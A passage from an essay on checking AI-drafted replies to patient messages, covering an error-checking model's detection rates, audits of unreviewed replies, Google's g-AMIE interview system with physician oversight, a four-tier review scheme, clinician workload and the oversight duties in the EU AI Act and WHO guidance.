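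The checker found 58% of the specific errors the physician had labelled when it had the past replies, and 29% when it didn't. The replies also reduced false alarms, but only 44% of the errors it reported with them matched the physician's labels. It flagged only 36 of the 100 drafts, so it must have passed at least 21 flawed ones.

Such a checker could still help a great deal. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 50 harmful errors, 33 got past the reviewers. If the checker flags 58% of the 50 and doctors correct every error it flags, 21 remain. If doctors still catch a third of those, 14 would get through. Even if they trusted the checker so much that they caught none, 21 would get through, which is fewer than the 33 without it.

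These figures assume that the checker finds harmful errors as well as it finds other errors, and that doctors act on its warnings even though more than half may be false. Neither assumption is certain. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* also cites a test in which 20 LLMs accepted false medical information 31.7% of the time, and 46.1% of the time when it was written in the style of hospital discharge notes. A checker might likewise accept errors in a draft that sounds professional.

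The checker also relies on local clinicians' past replies. These help it learn how a clinic works, but if the clinicians rarely asked about symptoms, it has little basis for flagging a draft that doesn't ask either. It also often missed violations of local procedures, some of them unwritten.

Chen and colleagues then ran the checker on 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. It flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians seem to reject many of the worse ones. Subtle faults, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, were relatively more common among the used drafts. This fits the idea that clinicians notice a wrong name more easily than a missing warning. But the used drafts had only 36 flagged errors, so the difference for each type of subtle fault may reflect one or two drafts.

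### Sending low-risk messages without review

Sarah Preum, who co-led the Dartmouth study of drafts, thinks AI could help more reliably with scheduling and prescription refills than with symptoms, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*. Sending AI replies about scheduling and refills without review would give clinicians more time for other messages. Utah's prescription pilot includes plans for something similar with renewals, but there seems to be no published study of AI replies sent without review and audited later.

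Random audits are a weak safeguard against rare errors. If a hospital sends 10,000 unreviewed messages a month and ten of them are harmful, auditors who read a random 5% would see none of the ten in about three months out of five. They would find more by also reading every message whose recipient wrote back, phoned or came to the emergency department within a week.

The arrangement also depends on sorting messages correctly, because a patient may mention a symptom in a refill request. A cautious system would let a message skip clinician review only if it contained a request on an approved list and nothing else. Clinicians would then review some harmless messages, but that is much less serious than missing a symptom such as a swollen lip.

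### Letting AI ask, but not advise

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice. One part of the system asks the questions, and another checks each of its replies and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. At the end, the system summarises what the patient said and asks them to confirm it. It then gives a physician a note and a proposed message to the patient. The physician can edit both, send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

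The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient in three text consultations, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write up the case. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and another group of physicians graded the results.

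| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as judged by software | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer sent the proposed message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Reviewing its cases took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, although the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study.

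The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they are. They had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians normally link their questions to a diagnosis as they go. Most of the researchers worked for Google. The results are stronger evidence that AI can take a thorough history than that it is a better clinician.

Oversight was the weaker part. The graders thought the overseer's final decision was appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and when they disagreed with it, they mostly objected to how the overseer had edited the notes. g-AMIE's notes were also longer than the clinicians' and took considerable effort to review. In one case, g-AMIE had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The overseer could check the full transcript, but had to read it in addition to the note.

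g-AMIE withholds its conclusions from the patient but not from the physician, who sees the proposed diagnosis on the same screen as the transcript. The design therefore does nothing to prevent anchoring. A hospital could combine it with independent judgement by showing the physician the history first and revealing the diagnosis only after she has entered her own.

### Matching the check to the text

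A hospital that uses several of these arrangements needs a rule for choosing between them. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes four tiers of AI output:

| Tier | Kind of output | Example | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft or summary | A referral letter put together from the record | Clinician review before it is sent |
| 2 | Reminder | A patient on long-term steroids is due a bone scan | A traceable source, and a log of whether the clinician acted |
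| 3 | Suggestion | Possible diagnoses for an unexplained lung disease | Independent clinical judgement, and a recorded reason for accepting or rejecting it |
| 4 | Claim about evidence | Two drugs must not be combined | A citation to the original evidence, and a formal audit by the institution |

The hospital assigns each tool a tier before introducing it. If the tool produces output that belongs to a higher tier, the stricter rules apply to the whole interaction. A summary tool that adds an unrequested diagnosis, for example, moves from Tier 1 to Tier 3, and the software should alert the clinician.

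The scheme requires hospitals to identify the kind of claim they are checking, but one short reply can include statements from every tier. "Thank you for writing" is a draft, "your blood test is due" is a reminder, "the tablets are probably causing your cough" is a suggestion, and "lisinopril can cause a dry cough" is a claim about evidence. If the highest tier governs the whole reply, most clinical messages will need a formal audit, and no clinic could audit that many. It would be more practical to check each statement according to its own tier and have the institution approve common statements about drugs once, in advance.

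The tiers also don't measure how much harm an error could do. A Tier 1 summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient, while a false Tier 4 claim about a hand cream may do no harm. The triggers for a stricter check depend on what the software writes, so they would not detect a draft that fails to address a swollen lip. The essay separately says hospitals should consider how harmful an error could be and whether they could reverse it. Both should affect the choice of arrangement at least as much as the tier does.

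### Three messages

Suppose the man asks for more lisinopril and mentions nothing else. The software can confirm, without review, that the clinic has received his request. The renewal is a medical decision, so a clinician should authorise it, or the software should follow a protocol that clinicians have approved and tested. The protocol could require an unchanged dose, a recent blood pressure reading and a recent kidney test. If any requirement isn't met, or he mentions a symptom, a clinician takes over.

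Now suppose a blood test shows a potassium level of 5.9, above the upper limit of about 5. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and high levels can disturb the heart's rhythm, but a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high reading. The AI drafts a message that describes the level as "slightly raised" and suggests repeating the test at his next routine visit. The doctor should make her own judgement first. She looks at his earlier results, kidney function and other drugs, and decides that he needs another test within days. The software can then draft a plain-language explanation of her decision, and a checker could compare the number and date in the draft with the record.

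Finally, the man writes on a Sunday night that he has coughed up a little blood and is terrified. He shouldn't have to wait until Monday for a reply. The portal should immediately show him instructions that clinicians wrote in advance on when to call an ambulance and how to reach the doctor on call. AI can then ask how much blood there was and whether he is short of breath, and pass his answers to that doctor. She decides what the blood may mean and should probably phone him.

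g-AMIE's rules would need an exception for such a case. When an actor asked whether his symptoms could be cancer, it acknowledged his worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities. This is reasonable for a diagnosis. But its definition of individual advice also covers referrals and other steps suited to the patient, and could therefore include "go to the emergency department now". A system that interviews frightened patients must be allowed to send them for urgent help.

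### Five hundred messages a week

Tim Burdick, the family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, told Connecticut Public that he can have roughly 500 messages a week. He sees patients from nine to five and may still be working at half past nine in the evening. If he spent two minutes checking a draft for each message, he would need nearly 17 hours a week, or more than two working days, on top of his clinics.

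A clinician with 500 messages a week would need almost 22 hours to write every reply from scratch at the pace of the physicians in Groningen, so careful checking could still save time if most drafts needed little editing. But if the hospital sets aside one hour a day for messages, the clinician has five hours a week, or 36 seconds per message, and the hospital cannot truthfully claim that the clinician reviews every draft properly.

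Sorting the messages would help. Suppose 250 of the 500 are administrative and can go out without his review. He spends two minutes on each of 200 ordinary clinical messages and five minutes on each of 50 serious ones. This takes just under 11 hours, almost six hours less than before, and gives each serious message more than twice as much time. If the hospital can't provide 11 hours, it needs to pass more messages to nurses and pharmacists or hire another doctor, because asking him to read faster would only lead him to approve more messages without properly reviewing them.

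### When review does more harm than good

Mandatory review can also harm patients. A draft that correctly tells someone to go to hospital may sit in the inbox overnight, and a doctor may change a correct answer into a wrong one.

The g-AMIE study gives some support to the second worry. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual ways of grading notes may not suit text written by AI. The overseers also often added urgent steps, which would not raise a diagnosis score. But the study found no significant overall benefit from editing, so hospitals should not assume that a doctor's changes make a message safer.

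The objection becomes stronger as drafts improve, because reviewers have fewer harmful drafts to correct. In the earlier example, reviewers correct 17 of the 50 harmful drafts in every 1,000, so review does more harm than good if they introduce harmful errors into more than 17 of the other 950, or about 1.8%. If better software reduces the harmful drafts to ten and reviewers correct three, the limit falls to three in 990, or about 0.3%.

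Sending AI replies without human review is ethically adequate for a particular kind of message if the hospital has compared reviewed and unreviewed replies to real messages of that kind and found the unreviewed ones no more harmful. The comparison should include the effects of waiting for a reply. Errors should also be easy to reverse, and patients should be able to reach a person quickly. Appointment requests may soon meet this standard, and some refill requests could too.

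The objection fails where clinicians often know something the software doesn't, or where the answer depends on what the patient values. Results from sixty cases with actors cannot justify ending the review of real messages about symptoms.

Because of delay, whether a clinician must review a message before it is sent should also depend on the advice it gives. Software could send "get help now" immediately but hold "you can wait" until a clinician agrees. Suppose 1,000 messages about symptoms arrive overnight, ten of them urgent, and the software refers nine of the urgent patients and 50 others to a nurse's telephone line. The nurse would take 50 unnecessary calls, but nine urgent patients would get help hours earlier. The tenth would still be waiting for a clinician to read the held messages, so the hospital should not leave those until the following afternoon.

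### What the EU and the WHO ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

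These rules cover power and knowledge well but do less to protect attention. Doctors who are aware of automation bias still need time to review outputs carefully, and Article 14 does not limit how many outputs one person may review. It also does not address conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for clearing the inbox. A hospital could interpret "support" as including enough time, but the law does not explicitly require this.

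The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

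It is uncertain whether a drafting tool would count as high-risk. It could qualify as a "safety component" of a product, but the new regulation excludes from that category software meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency, and a vendor could describe drafting in those terms. The tool could still qualify as high-risk if it is itself a medical device.

Draft EU guidelines state that human involvement in a decision does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class. In California, however, a clinician's review removes the duty to notify the patient, and under US federal law, software can fall outside the rules for medical devices if a clinician can review its reasoning. The EU approach fits the evidence better because it requires the maker to make oversight effective, rather than using oversight as a reason to relax the requirements on the software.

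The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce its guidance, but it asks for more in some respects. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the WHO says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions and calls for points of human supervision before and after a system goes into use. In its 2024 guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data, it warns of automation bias and recommends that independent auditors examine widely used systems after release and publish their findings. Such audits would help most with messages that no clinician reads before they are sent. They could also show whether clinicians have enough time to review the other messages, if the auditors measure this.
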